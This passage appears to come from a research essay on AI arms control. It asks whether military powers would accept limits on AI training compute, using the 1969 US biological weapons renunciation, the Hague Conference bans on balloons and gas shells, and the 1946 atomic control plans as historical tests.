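# Do states give up only the weapons they can do without? Decisive military value and limits on AI training

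## The argument and its terms

Arms control means agreements by which states limit the weapons they research, build, deploy or use. Such agreements are uncommon, and their record is mixed. States have outlawed blinding lasers and poison gas, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons. Over the past few years, researchers have proposed a new kind of arms control, a limit on the training of artificial intelligence, and some of them want it to bind armed forces and intelligence services as well as private companies. History gives one reason to doubt that a military power would accept a limit on its own defense program. Powerful states have tended to give up the weapons they could spare, and they may not think they can spare advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work.

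### What a training limit would limit

A current AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. Computers give the model text, images or practice problems, score what it produces, and adjust the numbers slightly so that the next attempt scores a little better. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. When someone later asks the finished model a question, the chips do a much smaller computation, called inference.

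Engineers measure the computation used to train an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by twenty-five zeros) poses a systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. A United States executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026). Neither rule caps the computation used in training, because a developer that exceeds the threshold must file reports or run tests but may continue.

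Governments care about what a model can do, and computation serves as a proxy for that. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), regulators would rather set rules by capability, but people often learn what a model can do only after it is trained or even released. Developers can estimate the computation before training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that outsiders who run or monitor the data centre may also be able to check it, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that few firms make the chips.

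The measure is still imprecise. Better algorithms get more from the same computation, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Computation at inference can also replace some training. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons at length before it answers. Developers also report the figures themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking them. A domestic regulator can tolerate these defects for a while. Military rivals would find that harder, since each would worry that the other was staying under the threshold while building what it was meant to prevent.

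### Limits on training and limits on use

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) distinguishes arms control measures that restrict access to the underlying technology, ban development and production, limit numbers, or regulate use in war. A rule that no AI system may order a nuclear launch is a limit on use. A state that accepts it can keep its models, continue improving them and use them for anything else. A training limit applies earlier, by capping the computation or capability that may go into any model, whatever its purpose. A model that is never trained cannot be used for intelligence analysis, weapons design or cyber operations.

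A state therefore gives up more under a limit on training than under a limit on use, but the training limit may also hold better. Scharre and Lamberth found that rules allowing submarines and bombers for some purposes but not others broke down in wartime, when the practical pressures were greatest. Outright bans did better, and so did the complicated treaties between Washington and Moscow, which governed production and deployment in peacetime and needed only two parties to agree. A government's use of AI looks especially hard to police. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling models at the point of use and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

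If limits on AI training applied only to companies, every government could still train in secret what its own firms could not, and its rivals would expect it to. The stricter proposals therefore cover defense programs too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that sets the limits in FLOP and would check them by tracking chips. They concede that the political will does not yet exist.

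Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably out of reach, partly because "no AI" is too vague to police. They compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" by late nineteenth-century states. A numerical ceiling on training mostly avoids that objection, because it sets a specific limit and leaves armies free to use smaller models to schedule maintenance or analyze satellite images. But it doesn't remove the other obstacle, that states may badly want the models above the ceiling.

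### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting a refusal runs as follows.

1. Major powers renounce a weapons program only when they judge the weapon marginal or redundant.
2. They judge advanced AI to be decisive.
3. A training limit that binds defense programs would make them renounce advanced AI.
4. They will therefore refuse such a limit unless that judgement changes.

A major power here is a state that could build the weapon itself, since a state that could not build it gives up little by promising not to. Renouncing means giving up a whole class of capability, while a cap limits the amount or quality of something the state keeps.

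Step 3 therefore depends on whether advanced AI needs more computation than the treaty allows. If it does, the treaty amounts to renunciation; if it needs less, the treaty is a cap, and states have accepted many caps. Nobody knows in advance how much computation advanced AI needs, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount, so the same treaty could begin as a renunciation and become a cap with no change to its text.

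Step 1 is the main historical claim. The historian Bret Devereaux (2020) defends it most bluntly, arguing in *Collections* that weapons get banned once the great powers have no more use for them, and that those powers may then enforce the ban on everyone else. He notes that most states which expect to fight a conventional war have stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth largely agree with him. They treat military value as the most important influence on whether states want arms control, and they cite two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who reached much the same view. But they call it "oversimplified" to say that no useful weapon can be banned. They point out that the mere threat of poison gas makes the enemy fight in masks, which slows soldiers down and worsens their aim, yet most states have refrained from using it.

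This dispute matters less for AI than it seems to. The forecast in step 4 depends only on the claim that powers never renounce what they judge decisive, not on the broader claim that they keep everything useful. Gas is no exception to the narrower claim, since on Scharre and Lamberth's account it was useful but not decisive. They class nuclear weapons as decisive and say this is why nuclear disarmament has failed. To refute step 1, a critic has to find a power that gave up a weapon it believed could settle a war.

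### Marginal, redundant, decisive

A marginal weapon adds little to what a state can already do. The biological weapons that the United States gave up in 1969 are the most likely example.

A weapon is redundant if it is useful in itself but does a job that another capability the state keeps already does. Devereaux calls the test for this "value-against-replacement" and applies it to gas. A mask costs about $270 and a protective suit somewhat less, and together they prevent most of the effect of a chemical attack, whereas no armour a soldier can carry will stop a one-ton bomb. An army with plenty of high explosive therefore gains almost nothing by adding gas. Gas was worth more to the Syrian government's forces during the civil war, because their alternative was a barrel packed with explosives and scrap. Whether a weapon is redundant thus depends on the rest of the state's arsenal, and the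 same program can be redundant for one state but valuable to another.

A decisive weapon is one that a state thinks can settle a war or a rivalry, and for which it has no substitute. Writers use "decisive" in three senses, some stronger than others, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

In its weakest sense, "decisive" means *battle-winning*, so the side with the weapon wins most engagements. That can fall well short of victory. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political outcome it fought for.

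A *war-settling* weapon decides who wins the war as a whole, or makes the outcome so clear that the other side gives in without fighting.

At its strongest, "decisive" means *lasting dominance*. The usual term for this is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that such an advantage depends on the holder's surroundings, since a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy.

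*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a related term, "decisive military advantage", for what the first state with superintelligent AI might hold over states without it. The leap in military capability must be sudden, because a gradual one would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. It must also remove the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. This is a stronger requirement than war-settling, but may fall short of Bostrom's world domination.

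The four-step argument does not need Bostrom's standard. Nuclear weapons have never given any state lasting dominance, yet their owners have kept them, so believing that AI is war-settling should be enough to make a state refuse limits. Showing that AI cannot deliver world domination therefore does not refute step 2. Evidence that generals expect AI to win battles does not establish step 2 either, because many weapons win battles and the historical claim is about weapons that do more than that.

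### Whose judgement, and of what

The argument concerns how valuable decision-makers believe a weapon is, which Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, call its "perceived military value". These beliefs can be badly wrong. At The Hague in 1907, governments agreed to prohibit launching projectiles from the air. *International Law and Totalitarian War*, an article written during the Second World War, says they did so partly because the weapon "then seemed unimportant" to military men. By 1923 they had seen what bombing might do, and a new set of proposed rules was not adopted.

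The belief that AI is decisive concerns a technology that does not yet fully exist. Mateusz distinguishes the claim that a superpower could in principle gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI from the claim that the United States could do so soon enough to justify the effort. A government might accept the first and doubt the second, or hold either with little confidence. Step 2 is worded as if governments either judge AI decisive or judge it not to be, but they more likely have a rough probability in mind. Even a one-in-five chance that AI will be decisive in war could lead a cautious government to refuse to give it up, and would be an equally good reason to want its rival to give it up.

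The word "they" is also too simple, because a weapon's value to an armed service can differ from its value to the state, and different people usually judge the two. *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald 1996) describes the Washington conference of 1921–22, where a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, still pushed through an absolute ban on its first use. During the Cold War, some American political leaders privately came to doubt that nuclear weapons were of much use, while others, especially in the military, still considered the smaller, tactical ones useful.

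Military services have their own interests, too. Between the world wars, American and British advocates of chemical warfare, together with the chemical industry, exaggerated the power of gas to save their departments and win protective tariffs. Step 1 concerns the judgement of the people with authority to renounce the program, usually the head of government and a few advisers. A general's opinion is evidence of what those people were told, which they did not always believe.

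### The danger of a circle

If a historian calls one weapon decisive because its owner refused to give it up, and another marginal because its owner let it go, Step 1 will fit every possible case. We also can't learn anything about AI from it, because the only way to find out whether a government judged AI decisive would be to wait and see whether it signed an agreement to limit it.

Price and Tannenwald found this circular reasoning in writing on chemical and nuclear weapons, and called it "backward teleology". It infers that the weapons were not very useful because states did not use them, then explains the non-use by that lack of usefulness. Devereaux does not wholly avoid it. He finds it hard to believe that the powers fighting the Second World War would have held back from gas if they had thought it could win the war, which infers their opinion from their conduct. He makes the same kind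 of inference when he says the Soviet Union lost interest in chemical weapons in the 1980s because it had worked out how little they could do. But he also has independent evidence, chiefly the casualty figures from the First World War and the low cost of protection, and his argument from that evidence is not circular.

The remedy is to use only judgements written down before the decision. Staff papers, military doctrine, budgets, war plans and minutes of meetings can all serve, though all can mislead. Officials sometimes write a staff paper to justify what a president has already settled on, doctrine can be years behind commanders' thinking, and a budget may reflect a senator's interest in a local factory. A judgement is most useful when it compares the weapon with the alternatives, reached the people who decided, and came from people with no stake in the answer. Such records make it possible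 to test step 1, which would be false if a government judged in its own papers that a weapon was irreplaceable and could settle a war, then gave it up while free to keep it.

Price and Tannenwald raise a further objection that dated records cannot resolve. They argue that when states did not find a weapon useful, it was often because a taboo already existed. An army that regards gas as disreputable does not train with it, buys little of it and works out no good way of using it, so its staff can sincerely report that gas is of little use. That report would predate the decision and pass the test above, but it would still be partly a product of the norm. A low estimate of a weapon's utility, even an early and honest one, is therefore weaker support for step 1 than it looks. A high estimate followed by a refusal raises less difficulty.

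### A weapon worth having only alone

Step 1 has a gap even if the evidence is clean and the definitions are fixed, as an invented example shows. Two states, A and B, could each build a transmitter that silences the radios of any army that does not own one. If only A has it, A wins any war between them. If both have it, the transmitters cancel out and each state has wasted its money. Having the transmitter alone is worth 10 to a state, facing it without one is worth −10, and when both have it, each gets −1. In each cell below, A's result comes before B's.

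| | B renounces | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A renounces** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **A builds** | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

The general staff of each country will report, truthfully and in advance, that the transmitter would settle a war and has no substitute, so it is decisive by any fair definition. Yet each country is better off by 1 if both give it up than if both build it.

Both states may still build. A does better by building whatever B does: it gets 10 rather than 0 if B renounces, and −1 rather than −10 if B builds. B faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two states stay in it because each fears being the only one to keep the bargain. Now suppose each state could see the other start building in time to finish a transmitter of its own. Neither could then build alone. Each would get 0 if both renounced and −1 if both built, so both should sign.

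So a state might give up a decisive weapon if the weapon is valuable only because its rival lacks it, and if breakout, a sudden or secret breach of the agreement, would be detected soon enough. Step 1 as usually stated leaves out this possibility because it assumes that a weapon has a single value to its owner. A treaty that binds both sides takes away only the value the weapon would have had if both sides were armed with it. Scharre and Lamberth come close to this point when they say that the appeal of arms control depends on how a state weighs its wish to keep a weapon against its wish to deny that weapon to its adversaries.

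Few real weapons are as pure a case as the transmitter. A nuclear arsenal deters attack even when the enemy has one, so a state with the weaker conventional army would lose by an agreement that abolished both arsenals. An arsenal is also useful against third countries. How far advanced AI resembles the transmitter is disputed. Katzke and Futerman hold that military advantage from it is "necessarily relative", but they add risks that the table omits. In their view, a race exposes even the leader to a pre-emptive attack, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. If those risks lower the value of building alone from 10 to, say, −2, a state does best to abstain when it expects its rival to abstain, and to build only when it expects the rival to build. They call this a trust dilemma and think verification could resolve it.

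Their optimism rests on the assumption that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the economy. That is doubtful, because the firms that carry out the largest training runs do so to sell the results. To the extent that the same model would also run factories and speed up research, a state that forgoes it loses those benefits, whatever its rival does.

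## Biological weapons: a program judged marginal and given up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had been developing since 1942. No treaty obliged him to, and no other country gave up anything in return. The decision is a good first test of the claim that powers renounce only the weapons they can spare, because the State Department has since published many of the papers behind it, including what Nixon's advisers wrote about the weapons' value before he decided.

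### The review

Nixon inherited a biological weapons program that had succeeded in producing weapons. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in these weapons, wrote in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000) that the Army held seven biological agents by the late 1960s. Two were lethal bacteria, which cause anthrax and tularemia. Three were microbes meant to disable people rather than kill them, and two were toxins, poisons that living organisms produce. The Army had filled small bombs and spray tanks with these agents and stored them in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

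The Pentagon itself requested the review. In the spring of 1969, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked that the National Security Council, where the president and his senior advisers settle defense policy, immediately study the chemical and biological programs. His memo is the first document listed in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, then directed officials to examine the threat, the existing programs and the possible alternatives in the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 59*.

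The study took about six months, partly because the Defense Department was late with its share. In October the National Security Council staff condensed the findings into ten pages. The staff accepted that the weapons could do great harm, since a small amount of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles. But nobody could confidently predict the effects or confine them to the target. The agents also decayed in storage, so the Army had to keep replacing them. Replenishing its stock of wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000.

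Delay was a worse fault, because to retaliate with disease the United States would have to detect an attack, deliver its own agent, and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, the weapons would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They thought the disabling agents might help in a surprise attack on a poorly equipped enemy that could not hit back, but saw no value in them for deterrence.

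Defense Secretary Laird's office recommended keeping only defensive research, and every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

### The meeting of 18 November

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the minutes of the meeting at which General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put the Chiefs' case to Nixon. Wheeler argued that the main value of biological weapons was to deter others from using them. If deterrence failed and the United States had none of its own, it would have to respond with a massive conventional attack or nuclear weapons, which could lead to a wider nuclear war. No one could verify what the other side had, and the agents and their delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but if the government closed it, reopening would take two to three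 years.

This was an argument for cheap insurance. Wheeler did not suggest that biological weapons would win a battle, let alone a war.

Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, then questioned whether biological weapons would work as insurance. He estimated that the disease might take two weeks to incubate and that retaliation might take two more, and said scientists did not know how the disease would spread. Wheeler soon gave way, saying the chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones and would like a minimal research program directed at defense. Laird said biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that the country should renounce them. William Rogers, the Secretary of State, said there was not really much disagreement.

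Nixon announced the decision a week later. His formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), limited the biological program to defensive research but allowed work on offensive aspects needed to design defenses.

The low estimate of the weapons' value therefore came before the decision, and much of it came from the department that owned them. Wheeler's retreat is weaker evidence, because he may have changed his mind or may only have seen that he was outnumbered.

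An existing taboo may also have lowered the estimate of the weapons' military value, as Price and Tannenwald would expect. The United States had already renounced the first use of lethal biological weapons, so its officials judged them largely as a means of retaliation, the use for which a slow weapon is least suited. Ramsden (1971), an Army major, wrote in *The Ban on Biological Weapons* that the council had come to see them as essentially first-use weapons. A government willing to strike first might have rated them higher, but probably not by much, because the council's staff had also considered first use and thought the value of a full arsenal highly doubtful even for that.

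### Why chemical weapons stayed

In the same review, Nixon kept the country's chemical weapons. The stockpile held about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, including 13,000 tons of mustard gas, an older agent that Laird wanted to destroy. The rest included nerve agents, which act very quickly. If Soviet troops used gas in Europe, American retaliation with gas would force them to wear the same masks and heavy clothing as the Americans. Wheeler thought that neither side would gain an advantage if both had chemical weapons, but that a side without them would be at the other's mercy.

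Redundancy with nuclear weapons does not fully explain why Nixon treated chemical and biological weapons differently, because some officials considered chemical weapons redundant too. They argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a gas attack, and that the nuclear threat would be more believable if the United States could not retaliate with gas instead. The National Security Council staff observed that supporters of chemical weapons had not properly explained what use gas would be once a war turned nuclear. Chemical weapons survived these doubts because Laird, Wheeler and DuBridge all thought they were useful below the nuclear level, whereas none of the three was prepared to insist that biological weapons were.

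Laird also had a tactical reason for separating biological from chemical weapons. He told the meeting that people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose chemical ones, which he considered necessary for deterrence. Giving up biological weapons might protect the chemical program, and Nixon's order accordingly abolished the official term "chemical and biological warfare". Mauroni thinks the tactic failed, because Congress kept treating the two together and the modernization of chemical weapons suffered.

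Britain had made the same distinction in the draft treaty it proposed in the summer of 1969, which covered only biological weapons. British diplomats reasoned that some governments would be reluctant to give up gas because they thought they might have to use it in a future war. Governments did not conclude a treaty banning chemical weapons until 1993.

### Toxins, a harder test

Nixon's announcement left the status of toxins open. Toxins come from living organisms but are not alive, so they do not reproduce or spread from person to person. Officials could class them as biological weapons and renounce them, or as chemical weapons and keep them.

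Kissinger ordered a second study on the last day of 1969, in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*. Michael Guhin, a member of his staff, had advised him to base the decision on the toxins' "relative utility as chemical weapons" and their contribution to national security. The advisers settled on three options.

| Option | What the United States would keep | Who favored it |
|---|---|---|
| I | The right to make toxin weapons by any method | Admiral Moorer of the Joint Chiefs |
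| II | The right to make them by chemical synthesis only | Kissinger, DuBridge, Deputy Secretary of Defense Packard |
| III | Defensive research only | The State Department, the arms control agency, the information agency |

Kissinger told Nixon that he was not convinced toxins would have significant military utility. But the field was new, and he thought the government should not rule out "what may be a useful weapon system" until it knew what toxins could do. A small load might cover a large area, and one toxin, made by staphylococcus bacteria, was the most promising candidate for a weapon that disabled people without killing them. He also worried that if the United States gave up one chemical that it could make by chemical means, critics would ask why it did not give up all of them. In *Memorandum From the President’s Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, DuBridge preferred Option II because it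 would let the Pentagon develop synthetic toxins while answering most of the critics, since the military would no longer need biological production at Pine Bluff.

Kissinger wanted to preserve only a possibility, since nobody had yet synthesized a toxin of military interest. Officials expected that Option II would leave the country without toxin weapons for at least three to five years. The Joint Chiefs' representative on the review group said that synthesis was not a high priority for them.

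The case for Option III was mostly political. Elliot Richardson, the Under Secretary of State, and Gerard Smith, the director of the arms control agency, doubted that the country needed toxins on top of its other chemical weapons. They were more definite that keeping toxins would spoil the effect of the November announcement, make it harder to win support for the British draft, and complicate Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of gas and germs in war. Smith added that American interest in toxins might stimulate interest in other countries. In *What Policy for Toxins?* (1970), the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson told Kissinger that the United States would lose "nothing of important value" by treating toxins as biological weapons.

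Kissinger's memo recommended Option II. Nixon initialed it, but someone wrote "Option III" above his initials. In February 1970 the government renounced toxin weapons, however they were made.

Nixon gave up toxins even though his own adviser, Kissinger, had said they might prove useful. This does not strictly fit the claim that powers renounce only weapons they judge marginal or redundant, because Kissinger had judged toxins unproven. A better version is that a power may give up a weapon of unknown value when it expects that value to be modest and keeping the weapon would do serious political harm. None of the advisers suggested that toxins could decide a war. A president would find it much harder to overrule Kissinger's instinct to keep the option open if the possible gain were far larger, as it may be with advanced AI.

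### Killing power and military value

Secret tests had given the government good reason to take biological weapons seriously. In 20 trials in 1964, a Navy attack aircraft sprayed infectious bacteria over the Pacific at night, upwind of caged monkeys on five tugboats stationed as far as 100 miles away. One cloud was 32 miles long and travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. Tucker concluded in Issues in Science and Technology that the trials showed it was feasible to attack the populations of entire cities.

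He therefore called Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false". Nixon had said that the weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics. But in the trials the agents had behaved fairly predictably under a wide range of conditions, and none in the American arsenal spread from person to person.

Officials argued privately that the weapons were unpredictable, slow and redundant. The trials show that officials exaggerated the unpredictability, but not that they were wrong about the other two points. A country that can destroy a city with a missile in half an hour gains little from a biological weapon that takes two weeks to work.

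A country without nuclear weapons might draw the opposite conclusion from the same tests, since disease would give it a cheap way to threaten cities. Tucker thinks it plausible that American planners feared this, and that Nixon renounced the weapons partly to mislead such countries into thinking they were not worth the effort. Smith's advice on toxins shows that at least one senior official considered the example the United States was setting. Nixon's public statement is therefore poor evidence of what his government believed. The private papers are better evidence, but their low estimate of the weapons' value applied to a country that already had a nuclear arsenal. Such a country could also gain from a general ban, because it would deny poorer rivals a way to offset its military advantage, much as Devereaux would predict.

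### A treaty without inspectors

The American decision helped advance Britain's proposal, and in 1972 governments opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological or toxin weapons. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

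The US government knew early about the lack of on-site verification. The British draft had none either, and before the November meeting none of Nixon's advisers wanted to accept that draft unchanged. Yet the government could accept a weak treaty because it did not expect a country that cheated to gain much. The council's staff had described the biological threat as impossible to detect but still concluded that the United States did not need biological weapons to counter it.

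American officials wanted stricter verification for weapons they considered more important. In the 1970s, some of them proposed seeking firmer checks for chemical weapons than the biological treaty provided, though far less specific ones than in the nuclear arms talks. They reasoned that chemical weapons were of some importance to security but not vital. The biological convention is therefore a poor model for a treaty on a weapon that its members consider decisive, since they would have to guard against cheating more carefully.

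### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded the program it had begun in 1928. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes, alongside its military laboratories, and the program came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program mainly from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

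In notes for the November 1969 meeting, which Mauroni reproduces, Richard Helms, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, planned to admit that American intelligence agencies had very limited knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions in chemical and biological warfare. The agencies believed that Soviet doctrine reserved these weapons for retaliation in a general nuclear war.

Ken Alibek, a senior manager of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, later gave a fuller account. He said planners meant to use lethal agents, such as smallpox, plague and anthrax, against enemy cities in a total war, and other, mostly disabling agents against troops and supply centers well behind the front. He said they had also worked on delivering the lethal agents by long-range missile. Much of this rests on his memory, and the Russian military has not opened the archives that could confirm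 it.

If Alibek was right, Soviet planners gave biological weapons the role that Nixon's advisers had called redundant. The two countries had comparable nuclear arsenals but reached opposite decisions. Perhaps Soviet planners saw more value in killing the survivors of a nuclear attack. They may also have hoped that genetic engineering would produce better weapons, and leading Soviet biologists had reason to encourage that hope, because the military funded research they could not otherwise afford. Suspicion also played some part. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a cover story.

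The Soviet Union signed a treaty renouncing biological weapons but kept its program, so its case doesn't refute the claim that powers renounce only the weapons they can spare. It does show that having nuclear weapons is not enough to make a government give up biological ones, and that signing a treaty proves little about compliance when nobody can inspect.

Ed Regis, in his history of the American program, considered Nixon's decision a naive failure because Moscow cheated. Tucker, who reviewed the book, found this too harsh. He thought many more states would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own.

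### Utility, revulsion and a weak constituency

Ramsden, who wrote in 1971 without access to the classified papers, attributed Nixon's decision to public pressure, the wish for progress in arms control, and the difficulty of using the weapons. He thought the difficulty of use had been decisive, and the papers published since mostly support him.

Strong public pressure explains why the government reviewed its policy in 1969, after more than fifteen years without a review. The difference in perceived usefulness better explains which weapons it kept, because the pressure was mainly over chemicals. Critics at home and abroad attacked the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a trial of nerve gas. If the government had chosen which weapon to give up in response to public anger, it would more likely have chosen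 nerve gas.

Moral revulsion also made keeping biological weapons politically damaging. On the eve of the meeting, Laird told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare, and the council's staff thought the political damage from keeping a full arsenal would be unacceptable. Because the weapons had so little military value, even modest political damage could be reason enough to give them up.

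The program's weak support is harder to separate from its low utility. The program was small, about four-fifths of its budget went on research, development and testing, and the generals cared more about gas. Laird admitted to reporters that he had to overcome the chiefs' opposition, yet Ramsden found no public protest from the military after Nixon announced the decision. A more useful weapon would presumably have attracted stronger defenders. But opinions of how useful biological weapons were had changed before. American interest in them rose during the Korean War and again in the early 1960s, and the same review in either period might have ended differently.

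The 1969 decision shows that a major power can give up a weapon it considers marginal, even when acting alone and without inspections. None of the people involved in the decision believed that biological weapons were decisive, so it cannot show that a power would refuse to give up a decisive weapon.

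## Weapons that states refused to give up because they might be decisive

A test of whether states refuse to give up decisive weapons has to use weapons that officials believed might be decisive. Governments discussed restraint on several such weapons before they knew what the weapons could do. They debated gas shells and bombing from the air at The Hague in 1899 and 1907, atomic bombs in 1946, and the hydrogen bomb between 1949 and 1952.

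### The balloon ban

In 1899 the Russian government invited other governments to The Hague to discuss limits on armaments. It proposed banning the dropping of explosives from balloons, and a subcommittee voted almost unanimously to make the ban permanent. Balloons at the time could not be steered and carried very little.

A week later an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, moved to limit the ban to five years. *The Two Hague Conferences* prints his speech. Crozier had voted for the permanent ban, and he still thought it right to prohibit existing balloons, whose explosives would fall on soldiers and civilians alike. But he said inventors might one day produce a balloon that an army could use at the critical point and moment of a battle, so that "it would decide the victory". Such a weapon, he added, might reduce suffering by shortening wars. He argued against permanently banning a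 weapon that nobody had any experience of. Russia's delegate asked for ten years, but the conference unanimously adopted five.

According to *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, the time limit preserved governments' "liberty of action" in case inventors made progress. Governments had therefore given up the weapon only for as long as they expected it to remain useless.

The ban ended in September 1905, according to the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database. When the second conference met in 1907, delegates heard that a German airship had flown at thirty miles an hour and that the French prime minister had spent two hours over Paris in another. The conference still voted 29 to 8, with 7 abstentions, to renew the ban. Russia, which had proposed the original ban, voted against renewal, as did France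 and Germany.

In the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), the US military lawyer Ted Richard describes how states split over the ban. The states that refused it included France, which led the world in military aviation, Germany, which had a significant fleet of airships, and Russia, which was building one up quickly. Britain and the United States, which accepted it, had almost no military aircraft.

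Fear of rivals also influenced the vote. Japan abstained because not all the great military powers had agreed. It saw little use in accepting limits toward some of them if it still had to perfect air warfare against the rest. Germany had supported the ban in the subcommittee on condition that everyone else did, and French opposition probably changed its vote.

The 1907 ban was to last until the end of a third conference, which never met, so it has never expired. It has also never applied in a war, because it binds members only while every country in the war is a member. In 1942 the US War Department announced that it would not observe the ban.

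These votes are weaker evidence about decisive weapons than Crozier's phrase suggests, because he was talking about winning a battle, not a war, and the great powers were also protecting much more ordinary weapons. In 1899 the conference considered banning automatic rifles, which no army had yet adopted. Crozier concluded from the vote that no great power except Russia would accept limits on improvements that made weapons more efficient.

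### Mahan and the gas shell

Russia also proposed to ban shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. Supporters compared using gas to poisoning drinking water, and warned that gas shells fired into a besieged city would kill more civilians than ordinary shells. The American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, well known for his writing on sea power, voted against the ban at every stage.

Mahan gave his government three reasons. No country had put a gas shell into practical use or tested one properly, so the delegates could not know "whether the results would be of a decisive character" or whether the injuries would be excessive. People had once condemned firearms and torpedoes as cruel, but every navy now used them. He also thought it illogical to object to suffocating men with gas while allowing a torpedo to drown four or five hundred sailors at midnight.

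Only the first reason concerns military value, and it may not have decided the American vote. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1927) quotes the delegation's instructions, which stated that restraining American inventors was in general of doubtful wisdom and that nations could be expected to break such agreements under the temptations of war. Mahan may have been applying that policy to a new case. Ambassador Andrew White, who led the delegation, wrote in his diary that he was not satisfied with the American position, since gas might kill women and children in towns, but he asked what a layman could do against the leading military experts.

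Britain also voted no, because the vote was not unanimous, but it accepted the ban in 1907, leaving the United States alone in opposition. Germany had accepted the ban but still used chlorine on a large scale at Ypres in 1915. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* notes that this was technically allowed, because the gas came from canisters rather than shells, and that Germany was looking for a weapon to win the war. Governments had been willing to ban an untested weapon, but some stopped respecting the spirit of the ban once they hoped the weapon might be decisive.

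### International control of atomic energy

The atomic bomb was a much better candidate for a decisive weapon. In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but many people expected both sides to use them in the next major war, destroying cities and killing millions.

In March 1946 the State Department published a plan by a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal. A new United Nations authority would own and run every uranium mine and every plant that produced material for bombs. It would supply material to national power stations, inspect them, and do its own research, including on weapons. The advisers preferred ownership to inspection because they doubted that inspectors could police rival national industries. If only the authority could mine uranium, any mine it did not run would be a violation.

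Governments had never considered a plan like this for other weapons. A historical study excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* attributes the plan's "tenuous and fleeting" support to fear of the bomb, the shock of the recent war, and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for it.

President Harry Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order.

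| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Countries accept the authority and open their uranium deposits and plants to it | Countries sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States stops production and disposes of its bombs once controls work | The United States destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checking | The authority owns the dangerous plants and inspects the rest | Governments punish violations at home and discuss international controls later |
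| Veto over punishment | None | Permanent members keep it |

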